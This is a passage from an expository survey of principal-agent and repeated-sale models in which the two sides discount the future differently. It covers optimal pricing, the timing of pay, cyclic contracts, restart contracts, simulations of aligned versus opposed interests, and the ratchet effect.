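The seller needs only an approximate value of δ to choose these prices. In a five-round test with a seller's discount factor of 0.5, Vanunts and Drutsa found that a seller who misjudged δ by 0.02 still earned over 99% of the best possible revenue. With an error of 0.1, the seller still earned over 97% in most cases where δ was no higher than 0.4. For the big deal, a lower bound on δ is enough, as long as it is above the seller's own discount factor. The seller sets the first price as if δ equaled the bound, and a more patient buyer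 finds the offer even more attractive.

### Revenue is lowest when the two are equally patient

The table shows the best posted prices in the two-round example, where the seller's discount factor is always ½.

| Buyer's δ | First price | Second price after buying | Second price after refusing | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.409 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.538 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
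| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As the buyer becomes more patient, revenue falls until the buyer is as patient as the seller, and then rises. The reason for this low point doesn't depend on the example. Any seller can earn S × H(p*) by posting Myerson's price in every round, whatever the buyer's δ, and can't do better when the buyer is equally patient. The seller can earn more through early payment if the buyer is more patient, and through later payment and more revealing answers if the buyer is less patient.

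Whether a buyer's patience helps the seller also depends on the seller's own discount factor, δ_S. A seller with δ_S = ½ earns 0.5 from a fully patient buyer and only 0.409 from a myopic one. A seller who doesn't discount still earns 0.5 from the fully patient buyer but earns 4/7, or about 0.571, from the myopic one. Over the two rounds, the myopic buyer brings in (1 + δ_S)²/(4 + 3δ_S), which exceeds the patient buyer's 0.5 when δ_S is above about 0.78. The previous section's case for impatient buyers therefore depended partly on how patient its sellers were.

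### Where the result stops

To set these prices, the seller must know how values are distributed. Vanunts and Drutsa argue that internet companies can work this out from their records of past bids. Reviewers of the later paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, replied that those bids are strategic, so the seller may not be able to recover the true values from them. If the buyers have been patient, the records will contain many refusals like the one at 0.435 above.

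The theorems also cover only one buyer, and they require the seller to commit. Without commitment, a seller that had collected the big deal's first payment would want to charge for the goods it had promised for free. If an early purchase revealed that the buyer's value was high, the seller would want to raise the price more than it had promised. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) draws on earlier work by David Baron and David Besanko to show that a seller never earns more without commitment than with it. Vanunts and Drutsa think commitment is a reasonable assumption for advertising platforms, because they run so many auctions (hundreds of millions a day) that advertisers would soon notice a broken promise.

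The assumption that the buyer's value never changes matters even more for the comparison between buyers. Suppose the buyer in the example draws a new value in each round and doesn't know the second value during the first round. Every buyer expects the second unit to be worth 0.5, so the seller can sell it in advance for δ/2. If the seller also charges 0.5 for the first unit, it earns 0.25 + δ/2, which is 0.5 from an equally patient buyer and 0.75 from a fully patient one. A myopic buyer won't pay in advance, so the seller can only post a price of 0.5 in each round and earn 0.375. The seller therefore earns less from a myopic buyer than from an equally patient one, who was the worst buyer to face when values were fixed.

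Most private information lies between these extremes, changing over time but not completely. Krasikov and colleagues study a supplier that provides capital to a less patient firm whose productivity changes from period to period. If productivity is very persistent, the supplier must leave the firm a large profit to get honest reports, and prefers a myopic firm because myopia lowers this cost. If productivity changes quickly, the supplier prefers a patient firm, which will pay today for profits it expects to make later.

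## Paying an agent who is less patient than the principal

A seller who faces a more patient buyer can gain by collecting the money early, as in the "big deal". A principal who pays an agent also has to choose when to pay. Firms can usually borrow more cheaply than their workers, so a year's delay in pay costs the agent more than it saves the principal. That is a reason to pay early, but deferred pay gives the agent something to lose.

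### What it costs to make an agent wait

Suppose a principal employs an agent for two periods and does not discount. Working costs the agent 1 in each period. If the agent shirks, the principal has a 50% chance of finding out at the end of that period, in which case the principal dismisses the agent without pay. The agent has no savings, so pay cannot be negative.

In a single period with a wage of w, working is worth w − 1 to the agent and shirking is worth ½w. The wage must therefore be at least 2 for the agent to work. A wage of 2 leaves the agent a gain of 1 after the cost of working, which economists call a rent. Paying 2 in each of the two periods costs the principal 4.

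The principal can spend less, because an agent who shirks in period one also risks losing the job in period two. If the wages are w₁ and w₂, the agent works in period one as long as

½[w₁ + δ(w₂ − 1)] ≥ 1,

and works in period two as long as w₂ ≥ 2. The cheapest wages that meet both conditions are w₂ = 2 and w₁ = 2 − δ, for a total of 4 − δ. The principal has to pay 2 in period two anyway, so its effect on period one costs nothing extra.

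Deferring more pay than that costs extra. For each dollar the principal removes from w₁, it must add 1/δ dollars to w₂. If all the pay comes at the end, the agent needs 1 + 2/δ.

| Agent's δ | Pay 2 in each period | Pay everything at the end | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 4 | Impossible | 4 |

The principal spends the least on a fully patient agent. If the principal also discounts, by a factor δ_P, then replacing a dollar of period-one pay with period-two pay that the agent values equally costs the principal δ_P/δ in present value, where δ is the agent's discount factor. Paying everything at the end is then cheapest only if the agent is at least as patient as the principal.

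Waiting may also give the principal better evidence. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, study agents whose actions have consequences that appear gradually, and weigh the information gained by waiting against the agent's impatience and need for steady income. Suppose that only the work in period one matters, and that the principal detects shirking half the time by the end of period one and three-quarters of the time by the end of period two. The bonus must be at least 2 if paid at the end of period one and at least 4/(3δ) if paid at the end of period two, so the later bonus is cheaper if δ is above two-thirds. In an earlier draft, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019) show that if the agent is risk-neutral and less patient than the principal, the best contract needs at most two payout dates and rewards only the best possible record.

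Delay is more expensive if the agent is risk-averse, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, consider a principal who observes a noisy process for T periods, such as a patient's weekly weight, and then pays a bonus if the record looks more like high effort than low effort. Let D be the extra cost of high effort to the agent. Let b be the chance of passing this test with high effort and a the chance with low effort. The bonus must then give the agent a utility of

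(D/δ^T) × (1 − a)/(b − a).

A longer wait can make the test more accurate and so reduce the second factor, but it always increases the first factor. With δ = 0.9, waiting five periods multiplies the first factor by 1.69. If the agent's utility is the square root of the payment, that increase alone multiplies the bonus by almost 2.9.

*Dynamic PES with MPEC* computes how the agent's patience affects payments and effort over a long relationship. The principal pays a landholder according to the current quality of the environment, which the landholder's hidden effort improves. With the principal's discount factor fixed at 0.96, raising the landholder's from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.96 lowers the payment at the highest quality and increases effort at most levels of quality. Raising both discount factors together, from 0.96 to 0.99, also lowers the payments but reduces effort at most levels.

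The landholder's patience also affects which payment schedule works better. The most flexible schedule pays little until quality is high. At a discount factor of 0.96, it draws more effort than a straight-line schedule at most of the higher quality levels. At 0.8, the straight-line schedule draws more effort at nearly every level, although it also pays more.

### Trading early payoffs for late ones

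The difference in patience, which has so far only been an obstacle, also lets the two sides trade payoffs over time. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) showed this for two-player repeated games in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*.

Suppose a principal and an agent share 1 in every period, forever. The principal's discount factor is 0.9 and the agent's is 0.8. If they split each unit equally, each averages 0.5 per period. Now suppose instead that the agent takes everything for the first four periods and the principal takes everything afterwards. By their own discounting, their averages are

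agent: 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59; principal: 0.9⁴ = 0.66.

Both sides do better than under the equal split. This would be impossible if they discounted equally, because their averages could not add up to more than 1. In effect, the patient side lends to the impatient side. Fujishige and Chen (2013) show that a longer relationship generally increases the possible gains, because it gives the two sides more flexibility in timing their trades.

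From period five on, the agent repays the principal by receiving nothing, so an agent who can earn 0.1 per period elsewhere will leave. Making both sides more patient doesn't solve this, because the agent would still be giving up 0.1 in every remaining period for nothing. Lehrer and Pauzner prove that some trades are unsustainable however patient the players are, even though each player gains from the trade as a whole. In the example, a smaller trade that gives the agent 0.1 per period from period five on is sustainable, with average payoffs of 0.63 for the agent and 0.59 for the principal.

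People make such trades in the laboratory. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, gave the players in repeated coordination games different discount factors. When the difference was large, the less patient player often received the higher payoff at first, and the more patient player received it from then on. Even a small difference made coordination failures less common, because players could use it to decide who should go first.

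In employment, the right to quit can prevent an impatient agent from taking more now in exchange for less later. Chou, Itoh and Chen (2018), in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Hidden Action and Unequal Discounting*, study a principal who rewards hidden effort. When the principal is more patient than the agent, the best contract is the same in every period. The agent can't borrow against later periods because its payoff can never fall below what it could get elsewhere.

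If the principal is less patient than the agent, as a regulator facing an election might be, the opposite trade becomes possible, in which the principal takes more of the gains early and the agent's share grows over time. In the plan Chou and colleagues describe, the fixed salary rises with seniority, while bonuses shrink and penalties grow.

### Contracts that swing back and forth

When the agent is less patient than the principal, the principal gains from the difference by paying early, but paying late helps keep the agent honest. Opp and Zhu (2015), in *Impatience versus Incentives*, show that the best contract may resolve this conflict by alternating between periods that favour the principal and periods that favour the agent, even though the environment stays the same.

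Opp and Zhu build on Ray's *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (2002), where the two sides are equally patient. Ray's principal can commit to the current agreement but must be willing to continue at each date, and the agent can break the agreement. Ray proves that every efficient sequence of agreements eventually reaches a phase that gives the agent the most that any efficient sequence can. The principal saves rewards for the end because there they discourage the agent from cheating at every earlier date. Opp and Zhu make the agent less patient, so these late rewards become expensive. According to a footnote in *Dynamic Relational Contracts*, which cites a 2013 version of Opp and Zhu's paper, their agent can also leave with part of what the principal has just handed over.

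A small example shows how a cycle can arise. Each year, the agent could run off with goods worth 1 and two-thirds of that year's pay, but would lose the remaining third and the job. If u is this year's pay and V′ is the agent's promised utility from next year on, the agent stays honest as long as

⅓u + δV′ ≥ 1.

In this example, the agent's discount factor δ is 0.5 and the principal's is 0.7. The table compares three plans that keep the agent honest every year.

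| Plan | Present cost to the principal |
|---|---|
| 0.75 every year | 2.50 |
| Nothing in year one, 1.25 in year two, then 0.75 every year | 2.10 |
| Nothing in odd years, 1.5 in even years | 2.06 |

The alternating plan is the cheapest. Each payment of 1.5 keeps the agent honest for two years: in the year before the payment, the agent stays honest to receive it, and in the year of the payment, because dishonesty would reduce it by a third. The agent's promised utility therefore alternates between 1 at the start of an odd year and 2 at the start of an even year. The alternating plan costs only about 2% less than the plan that settles down. If the principal's discount factor were also 0.5, the two plans would cost the same, because a principal as patient as the agent would lose nothing by postponing pay.

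The cycle also depends on what share of the year's pay the agent would lose. If the principal's discount factor is δ_P, alternating payments are cheapest when that share is between δ/(1 + δ) and δ/(δ + δ_P), or between 33% and 42% in the example. Above that range, current pay is effective enough that a constant payment is best from the third year on. Below it, the principal relies mostly on future pay, and the swings in pay fade over time.

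*Impatience vs. incentives* (Zhu and Opp, 2014), a conference version of the same work, gives a similar general condition. The swings continue when the agent is less patient than the principal and the two forces conflict strongly. If one force dominates, every optimal contract settles down. The same happens if the agent is more patient, because both forces then favour later rewards.

### Restarts and shutdowns

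Opp and Zhu assume the principal knows everything relevant, but Krasikov and colleagues find a different kind of cycle when the agent has private information that changes over time. Their agent is the firm from the previous section, which buys capital from a more patient supplier. In each period, the firm's productivity is high or low, and only the firm knows which. The chance of high productivity next period is α_H if productivity is high now and α_L if it is low. The supplier commits to a contract, but the firm can leave at any time.

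A productive firm can pretend to be unproductive and ask for a lower price. To prevent this, the supplier must leave the productive firm a rent, which grows with the amount of capital offered to an unproductive firm. The supplier therefore gives an unproductive firm less capital than would be efficient. Krasikov and colleagues call this shortfall a distortion.

If the two sides were equally patient, the supplier could avoid most of this loss by promising the rent for later and charging for the promise now. A firm with discount factor δ will pay up to δx today for a rent of x tomorrow. But providing that rent costs the supplier δ_P·x in present value, so a supplier with the higher discount factor loses

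(δ_P − δ)x

on each such promise. The supplier still defers some of the rent, because this makes honesty cheaper to obtain today, but no longer defers as much as possible.

Since every promised rent now has a cost, the supplier keeps distorting the amount of capital to hold rents down. Let ρ_t measure the distortion after t low reports in a row since the last high report. Krasikov and colleagues prove that, if the supplier only has to stop productive firms from pretending to be unproductive, the best contract follows the recursion

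ρ₁ = a_H, and ρ_t = b·ρ_{t−1} + a_L after that,

where

b = (δ/δ_P)(α_H − α_L)/(1 − α_L),
a_H = (1 − δ/δ_P)·α_H/(1 − α_H),
a_L = (1 − δ/δ_P)·α_L/(1 − α_L).

A firm that reports high productivity always gets the efficient amount of capital. A firm that reports low productivity gets the amount that would be efficient if its productivity were lower by ρ_t times the gap between high and low productivity.

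Suppose productivity has an 80% chance of staying the same, the supplier's discount factor is 0.8 and the firm's is 0.6. Then b = 0.5625, a_H = 1 and a_L = 0.0625. Let the firm's output be 2√k times its productivity, where k is its capital, and set low productivity to 1. An unproductive firm's efficient amount of capital is then 1. The table shows how much it gets.

| Low reports in a row | Distortion ρ | Capital if high productivity is 1.5 | Capital if high productivity is 2 |
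|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Very many | 0.143 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The firm gets the least capital just after its productivity has fallen. After a high report, the odds are four to one that the firm will be productive again, so the supplier will probably have to pay any rent it promises for the next period. To keep that rent small, the supplier offers very little capital for the less likely low report. If productivity stays low, the distortion gradually shrinks but never disappears. The next high report restores the efficient amount of capital and makes earlier reports irrelevant, so the next low report restarts the sequence from the top of the table. Krasikov and colleagues call this a restart contract.

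In the last column, the supplier provides no capital for the first low report. This shutdown lasts one period here each time it occurs. If high productivity were 8 or more, even the smallest distortion in the table would stop supply, and the supplier would never serve an unproductive firm.

With equal discount factors, a_H and a_L would both be zero. The distortions would then occur only before the first high report, and would shrink towards zero even if that report never came. The difference in patience makes the cycle permanent.

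The recursion gives the best contract overall only if unproductive firms don't want to claim high productivity. They sometimes do, because the supplier owes a large rent to any firm that reports a recovery after a long run of low reports. The best contract is then much more complicated. But in Krasikov and colleagues' computations, with the supplier's discount factor at 0.8 and a small gap between high and low productivity, the best restart contract came within 4% of the optimum.

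They also prove that the supplier's average profit approaches the full efficient surplus if and only if the firm's discount factor approaches 1. It is not enough for the supplier alone to become more patient. But profit does not always rise with the firm's patience. In their computations, when productivity has a 90% chance of staying the same, the supplier prefers a firm that is either myopic or as patient as itself to one in between.

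### Hidden effort in continuous time

Models of hidden effort often use continuous time and discount rates. Let r_A be the agent's rate and r_P the principal's. In *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model*, DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006) study an agent who runs a project for investors and may secretly divert its cash. Hoffmann and Pfeil (2012) call this the "workhorse model" for finance in their lecture slides, *Dynamic Principal Agent Models*. Both sides are risk-neutral, but the agent is less patient (r_A > r_P). The agent also has little wealth, so the investors must cover any losses.

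The contract keeps track of the agent's promised utility, W. If the agent can enjoy a share λ of any cash it diverts, W changes over time according to

change in W = r_A·W − pay + λ × (cash flow above or below expectations).

The last term keeps the agent honest, because hiding a dollar reduces W by λ, which is what the agent gains by hiding it. But it also makes W depend on luck. If W falls to what the agent could get elsewhere, the investors have to end the project, even if the agent has been honest.

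A high balance W protects the project, so the investors pay the agent nothing while W is low and let it grow. But W grows at the agent's rate r_A, while the investors earn only r_P on the money they keep. Waiting therefore costs them (r_A − r_P)W per unit of time, the continuous-time counterpart of Krasikov and colleagues' (δ_P − δ)x. If r_A is 10% and r_P is 5%, a balance of 10 costs them 0.5 a year.

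The investors start paying when W reaches an upper limit, W*. If μ is the project's expected cash flow and B(W) is the value of the contract to the investors, this limit satisfies

r_P·B(W*) + r_A·W* = μ.

At that point, the expected cash flow just covers the returns that both sides require. A less patient agent requires a higher return on W, so paying earlier becomes worthwhile, even though it leaves a smaller cushion against bad luck.

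DeMarzo and Sannikov show that ordinary securities can implement this contract. The firm has long-term debt, equity and a credit line. The agent holds some of the equity and decides when to pay dividends. The firm must draw on the credit line when results are poor and can repay it when they are good. The agent pays dividends once the credit line is fully repaid, and the project ends if the firm uses it up.

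### When the principal is the less patient side

*Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal—agent problem?* (Possamaï and Touzi, 2020) studies a risk-averse agent and a principal who may be the less patient of the two. It adapts a model by Yuliy Sannikov in which both sides originally had the same discount rate. The principal chooses a stream of pay, a retirement date and a final payment, and there is no time limit.

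Suppose the agent's utility from a payment of m is m^(1/γ), where γ is greater than 1 and a higher γ means more risk aversion. The principal wants to give the agent a utility of y, measured at the start, through one payment at date T. The payment must provide a utility of y·e^(r_A·T) when it arrives, which takes that amount to the power γ in money. After the principal's own discounting, its present cost is

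y^γ × e^((γ·r_A − r_P)T).

If γ·r_A is greater than r_P, this cost rises with T, so the principal should not wait. If γ·r_A is less than r_P, the cost falls towards zero as T grows. With γ = 2, r_A = 2% and r_P = 5%, a payment made after 100 years costs the principal 37% of what it would cost today, and one made after 500 years costs less than 1%.

Possamaï and Touzi prove that a very impatient principal can exploit this even when effort is hidden. The principal can get as close to the first-best as desired with a series of incentive-compatible contracts. No best contract exists in this case, which they call degenerate, because the principal can always do better by promising more for later. If the principal is only moderately less patient than the agent, the problem has an ordinary solution, much like the one for a more patient principal. The threshold between the two cases depends on the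 agent's risk aversion. In the calculation above, it is where the agent's discount rate equals 1/γ of the principal's.

Outside the degenerate case, unequal rates still matter when the agent retires. The principal may be able to provide the promised utility more cheaply by paying the retired agent an income for some time before a final payment, rather than making a single payment at retirement. Possamaï and Touzi work out the cheapest plan for each level of promised utility. They then use its cost in place of the cost of a single payment, which lets them solve the rest of the problem almost as if the rates were equal.

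### Signing bonuses

A relationship with a fixed end date limits how long the principal can postpone payment. *Contracting with discretionary bonuses* (Alonso Alvarez, Ekren and Huang, 2025) studies a model in which the principal can pay a limited number of bonuses at dates of its choice, plus a payment at the end. Each bonus carries a small transaction cost. The agent is risk-averse in the same way as in the calculation above.

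Their theorems cover the first-best, where the agent must still get enough utility to accept the job. They give upper and lower bounds on the principal's value and show that it never reaches its maximum with a fixed end date and a fixed number of bonuses. As before, the principal should pay early if γ·r_A is greater than r_P and late if it is smaller, and timing makes no difference if the two are equal. A risk-averse agent must therefore be considerably more patient than the principal before late payment becomes worthwhile. With γ = 2, for example, the agent's rate must be less than half the principal's.

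The results on hidden effort are numerical. When the principal can pay one bonus before the final payment, the solutions fall into three groups, depending on the two discount rates and the agent's risk aversion. If the bonus is paid on the first day, it is called a signing bonus.

| Relative patience | Who gets a signing bonus |
|---|---|
| Principal much less patient than the agent | Nobody |
| Principal somewhat less patient | Agents with good alternatives elsewhere |
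| Agent less patient | Agents with poor alternatives, except the very poorest |

A signing bonus gives the agent part of the promised utility immediately, when an impatient agent values it most, and reduces what the principal still owes. The last row is an exception because the principal owes an agent with very poor alternatives so little that paying it all on the first day would leave the agent no reason to stay. An impatient agent who does get a signing bonus needs a larger one to have the same incentive.

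Signing bonuses gradually disappear as the number of bonuses increases. A principal with several bonuses can respond to events as they occur, and shifts more of the total to later bonuses. The principal also always does better by choosing the payment date as the relationship unfolds than by fixing it in advance.

Most of these numerical results concern when to pay a given agent, but some also compare agents who differ in patience. In their first-best computations, Alonso Alvarez, Ekren and Huang find that the principal's value falls as the agent becomes less patient. *Sequential optimal contracting in continuous time* (Alonso Alvarez, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with hidden effort and fixed payment dates, the principal's maximum profit also falls as the agent's discount rate rises. More frequent payments raise the principal's profit at every discount rate tested, but the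 model has no transaction costs.

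## How far the answer depends on shared or opposed interests

Patience helped in the consume-or-invest example, where the agent and the principal wanted the same things. It hurt the seller who tried to learn a price from a buyer. But those models also differ in other ways, such as whether money changes hands and whether the state changes over time. To isolate the effect of shared interests, Zhang and Conitzer ran computer experiments in which one number controlled how closely the agent's values matched the principal's. At each setting, they compared a fully patient agent with a myopic one.

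### Mixing the principal's values into the agent's

Zhang and Conitzer generated their environments at random. For each period, state and action, they drew the principal's value from the range 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. They drew a second number, R, in the same way and set

agent's value = η × principal's value + (1 − |η|) × R.

The parameter η runs from −1 to 1. The two sides have identical values at η = 1 and unrelated values at η = 0. At η = −1, the agent loses whatever the principal gains. The probabilities of moving between states were also random and depended on the action.

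Zhang and Conitzer call η a correlation parameter, but it differs from the usual statistical correlation. At η = −0.25, for example, the correlation between the agent's and the principal's values is about −0.32. With two actions, they would prefer the same one about 40% of the time, compared with 50% at η = 0 and 0% at η = −1.

The experiments allowed no payments, so the principal could encourage honesty only through the choice of actions. Zhang and Conitzer computed the principal's payoff for five pairings:

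1. the naive mechanism with an agent who always tells the truth;
2. the naive mechanism with a patient agent;
3. the naive mechanism with a myopic agent;
4. the best mechanism for a patient agent, with a patient agent;
5. the best mechanism for a myopic agent, with a myopic agent.

The first pairing gives the first-best, and the results for the other four are shares of it. Each result is an average over ten random environments. One set of experiments varied the number of periods, with two states and two actions. The other varied the numbers of states and actions, with two periods.

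### What the principal loses by trusting the reports

With two states and two actions, the naive mechanism yields about 75% of the first-best at η = −1 and about 85% at η = 0. The best mechanisms yield about 95% with either kind of agent. In the larger environments, the naive mechanism yields less than 20% at η = −1 and about 50% at η = 0, while the best mechanisms yield about 70% at η = −1.

A calculation for a single period comes close to these figures and helps explain them. With two actions, the better one is worth 2/3 to the principal on average, and the worse one 1/3. Half the time, the same action is best in both states, so a lie changes nothing. The other half, the agent can choose the action through its report. An agent with opposed interests picks the worse action, so the principal gets ½(2/3) + ½(1/3) = 1/2, which is 75% of the first-best. An agent with unrelated interests picks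 the worse action only half of those times, so the principal gets 87.5% of the first-best.

The principal could also ignore the reports and always take the action with the higher average value, which yields 94% of the first-best in this one-period setting. The table compares the experiments with the same calculations for two and ten states, each with as many actions as states.

| Case | Experiments, two states | One period, two states | Experiments, larger environments | One period, ten states |
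|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mechanism, η = −1 | About 75% | 75% | Below 20% | 16% |
| Naive mechanism, η = 0 | About 85% | 87.5% | About 50% | 58% |
| Best mechanism, η = −1 | About 95% | 94%, by ignoring reports | About 70% | 73%, by ignoring reports |

The naive mechanism does worse in larger environments because it offers a dishonest agent more actions to choose from. With ten states, the agent can usually obtain any of six or seven actions by lying, and at least one of them is likely to be very bad for the principal.

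Zhang and Conitzer describe the best mechanisms as remarkably robust to conflicting interests. The last row of the table suggests that this is because a principal in a random environment can do fairly well without the agent's information, which would make the robustness less impressive. They prove that when a patient agent's interests are completely opposed to the principal's, the principal loses nothing by ignoring the agent's reports, because the agent would use any influence it had to harm the principal.

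At the other extreme, η = 1, the principal achieves the first-best with a patient agent even under the naive mechanism. With a myopic agent, the principal still does worse under that mechanism, as in the consume-or-invest example, and the loss is larger in longer relationships.

### The crossover

Under the best mechanism for each, the patient and myopic agents are worth almost the same to the principal. The difference grows with the number of periods, and its sign depends on η. At η = −1, the myopic agent is noticeably more valuable. Its advantage shrinks as η rises and disappears at around −0.25. From there up to η = 1, the patient agent is worth more.

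It makes sense that the principal does better with a myopic agent than with a patient one at η = −1. Zhang and Conitzer point out that only a patient agent's interests are then opposite to the principal's. A myopic agent opposes the principal only in the current period, so it may reveal information that the principal can use against it later.

It is less obvious why the crossover lies below zero, where the two sides' interests still conflict on average. A guessing game adapted from one in Zhang and Conitzer's proofs shows how this can happen. A coin is heads or tails up with equal probability and stays that way for two rounds. Only the agent can see it. The agent reports what it sees, and the principal then guesses once in each round, without learning whether the first guess was right. A correct guess is worth 1 to the principal in round one and x in round two, where x is between 0 and 1.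 The agent gets 1 each time the principal guesses wrong.

With a myopic agent, the principal should ignore the report in round one, since the agent would otherwise lie to cause a wrong guess. The first guess is then right half the time. But the agent now has no reason to lie, so the principal can use the report in round two and gets ½ + x in total.

A patient agent would lie under that plan to spoil the second guess. The principal can instead commit to guessing what the agent reports in round one and the opposite in round two. An honest agent then wins only the second round, and a liar wins only the first. Both get 1, and by the usual convention an indifferent agent is honest. (The principal could make honesty strictly better by occasionally guessing wrong on purpose in round one.) The principal gets 1, which is the most any mechanism can achieve with a patient agent.

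| Value of a correct second guess, x | Principal's payoff, myopic agent | Principal's payoff, patient agent | First-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

The principal and the agent disagree about every guess in this game, but the principal still does better with a patient agent whenever x is below one-half, because the two sides also disagree about how much each round matters. The principal loses little by giving up the second round, and a patient agent values that round enough to be honest in the first in exchange. At x = 1, the rounds matter equally to both sides, so the principal gains no more from this trade than from tossing a coin for each guess.

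The random environments probably offer many trades of this kind. At η = −0.25, the agent's value puts three times as much weight on R as on the principal's value, so the agent will care a lot about some choices that hardly matter to the principal. A patient agent will be honest now in return for a favourable choice later. Zhang and Conitzer give a similar explanation, that even with mildly opposed interests, the two sides can find a middle ground where cooperation is worth more to the principal than exploitation.

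### How much weight the crossover can bear

The figure of −0.25 is only a rough estimate. The results for patient and myopic agents are close around that point, so a small error in either average could move the crossover a long way. Such errors are likely because each average covers only ten environments. In the checklist for the conference version, Zhang and Conitzer marked the questions about error bars and code as not applicable.

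The small gap between the two agents may also come from the random environments. With two states and two actions, if a principal who ignores the reports already gets about 94% of the first-best, the choice of agent can change the result by at most about six percentage points. Also, because Zhang and Conitzer drew the transitions at random, last period's state often reveals little about the current one, so a principal gains little from a myopic agent's past honesty.

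When the state persists, the principal can do much better with a myopic agent than with a patient one. In Zhang and Conitzer's original guessing game, there are n equally likely states, and only the second guess counts. A myopic agent reveals the state in the first round, so the principal gets a payoff of 1. A patient agent has an incentive to mislead the principal, who then gets only 1/n, or 0.01 with 100 states.

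The experiments also cover only the two extremes of patience, and the results for agents in between need not lie between them. In the coin game, the principal's best payoff with an agent whose discount factor is δ is

- x + (1 − δ)/2 if δ is at most x;
- (1 + δ)/2 if δ is at least x.

When x = 0.5, the principal gets 1 from either a myopic or a fully patient agent, but only 0.75 from an agent with δ = 0.5. Someone who tested only the two extremes would find no difference and could wrongly conclude that patience doesn't matter. The principal's payoff is lowest at δ = x because both sides then give the second round the same weight relative to the first, which makes their interests exactly opposed over the whole game. For a similar reason, a seller's revenue was lowest when the buyer was exactly as patient as the seller.

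### A similar experiment, and an open question

*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* reports the closest thing to a replication, but with the roles reversed, so that the principal has the information and the agent takes the actions. The agent's rewards come from the same mixing formula, with β in place of η. Most of the environments have ten states, ten actions and ten possible values of the principal's private information. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.8 when the agent is far-sighted, and each result is an average over at least 20 environments.

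The differences between myopic and far-sighted agents were again very small, which the paper attributes mainly to the random environments. When transitions are random, every action leads to the same future rewards on average, so a far-sighted agent has little reason to act differently from a myopic one. The same explanation may apply to Zhang and Conitzer's results, since they also drew their transitions at random.

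The comparison may also understate the value of a far-sighted agent. The results for that agent come from a strategy in which the principal threatens to stop giving information if the agent ever disregards the advice. This strategy is effective but may not be the best, whereas the results for the myopic agent come from the best strategy.

An example in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* shows that patience can matter a great deal in an environment with more structure. The principal wants the agent to reach a particular state and can attract it part of the way there by offering information. If the principal reveals everything, a myopic agent continues to the desired state and the principal gets 6, but a far-sighted agent keeps going back for more information and the principal gets only 4/3. The principal can make the far-sighted agent continue too by threatening to withhold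 information.

The paper's other experiments use random road networks with 20 junctions and 100 roads, where the agent wants a quick journey and the principal prefers certain routes. The kind of agent made a more visible difference in these experiments. The principal's results with the chosen signals, with no signals and with full control of the agent were closer together when the agent was far-sighted than when it was myopic. The principal's advice therefore seems to matter less to an agent that plans the whole journey.

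Zhang and Conitzer ask for a proof that a patient agent is worth more than a myopic one unless interests are strongly opposed, and for a formula for the crossover. The crossover is known exactly in some narrow cases. In the coin game, it is at x = 0.5. In the two-round pricing example, the seller prefers a myopic buyer to a fully patient one when the seller's discount factor is above about 0.78. But these thresholds depend on how much each side values the future, so neither translates into a value of η.

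Later work on related models addresses other questions. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) considers an agent who has no private information but must be willing to stay, so the principal doesn't need to encourage honesty. In *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) combine mechanism design and persuasion in one model, where each side may have private information and both may act. They study how to compute or learn the principal's best policy when both sides are far-sighted. This leaves open how the principal's payoff would differ if the agent were myopic.

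## What changes when the principal cannot commit

In most of these models, the principal announces its rules in advance and follows them, even if it later learns something it would like to exploit. Many real principals can't do this. A new government can drop its predecessor's plans, and a manager can raise next year's target after a good year. An agent who looks ahead then has to consider how the principal will later use what it learns today.

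Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) described basing future targets on current performance as almost universal in economic planning. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studied a planner who cannot commit to how it will revise a firm's incentives. The firm produces less than it could because high output would lead the planner to set tougher terms later. This ratchet effect also occurs in offices, where typists who work quickly are soon given more work.

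### Two rounds with a buyer worth 2 or 1

Suppose a buyer's value for a unit is either 2 or 1, with equal probability, and is the same in each of two rounds. The seller does not discount and sets each round's price when that round begins.

If the first price is above 1, only a high-value buyer will accept it. A purchase therefore reveals the high value, and the seller charges 2 in round two. A refusal leads the seller to infer a low value and charge 1. A high-value buyer gains 2 − p by accepting a first price of p, and δ(2 − 1) = δ by refusing and buying later. The buyer accepts if

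2 − p ≥ δ, or p ≤ 2 − δ.

At a first price of 2 − δ, the seller collects 2 − δ and then 2 from a high-value buyer, and only 1 from a low-value buyer. The average revenue is

½(4 − δ) + ½(1) = 2.5 − δ/2.

The seller earns 2.5 from a myopic buyer but only 2 from a fully patient one. A committed seller could earn 2 without learning anything, by charging 1 in both rounds or 2 in both rounds.

Even a seller who could commit would earn at most 2.5 − δ/2 here, so the buyer's patience causes this fall in revenue, not the lack of commitment. Commitment does matter when high values are more common. Suppose three buyers in four have a value of 2. A committed seller can then charge 2 in both rounds and earn 3, however patient the buyer is. But an uncommitted seller who takes a refusal to pay 2 in round one as a sign of a low value will cut the price to 1. High-value buyers who expect the cut will wait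 for it.

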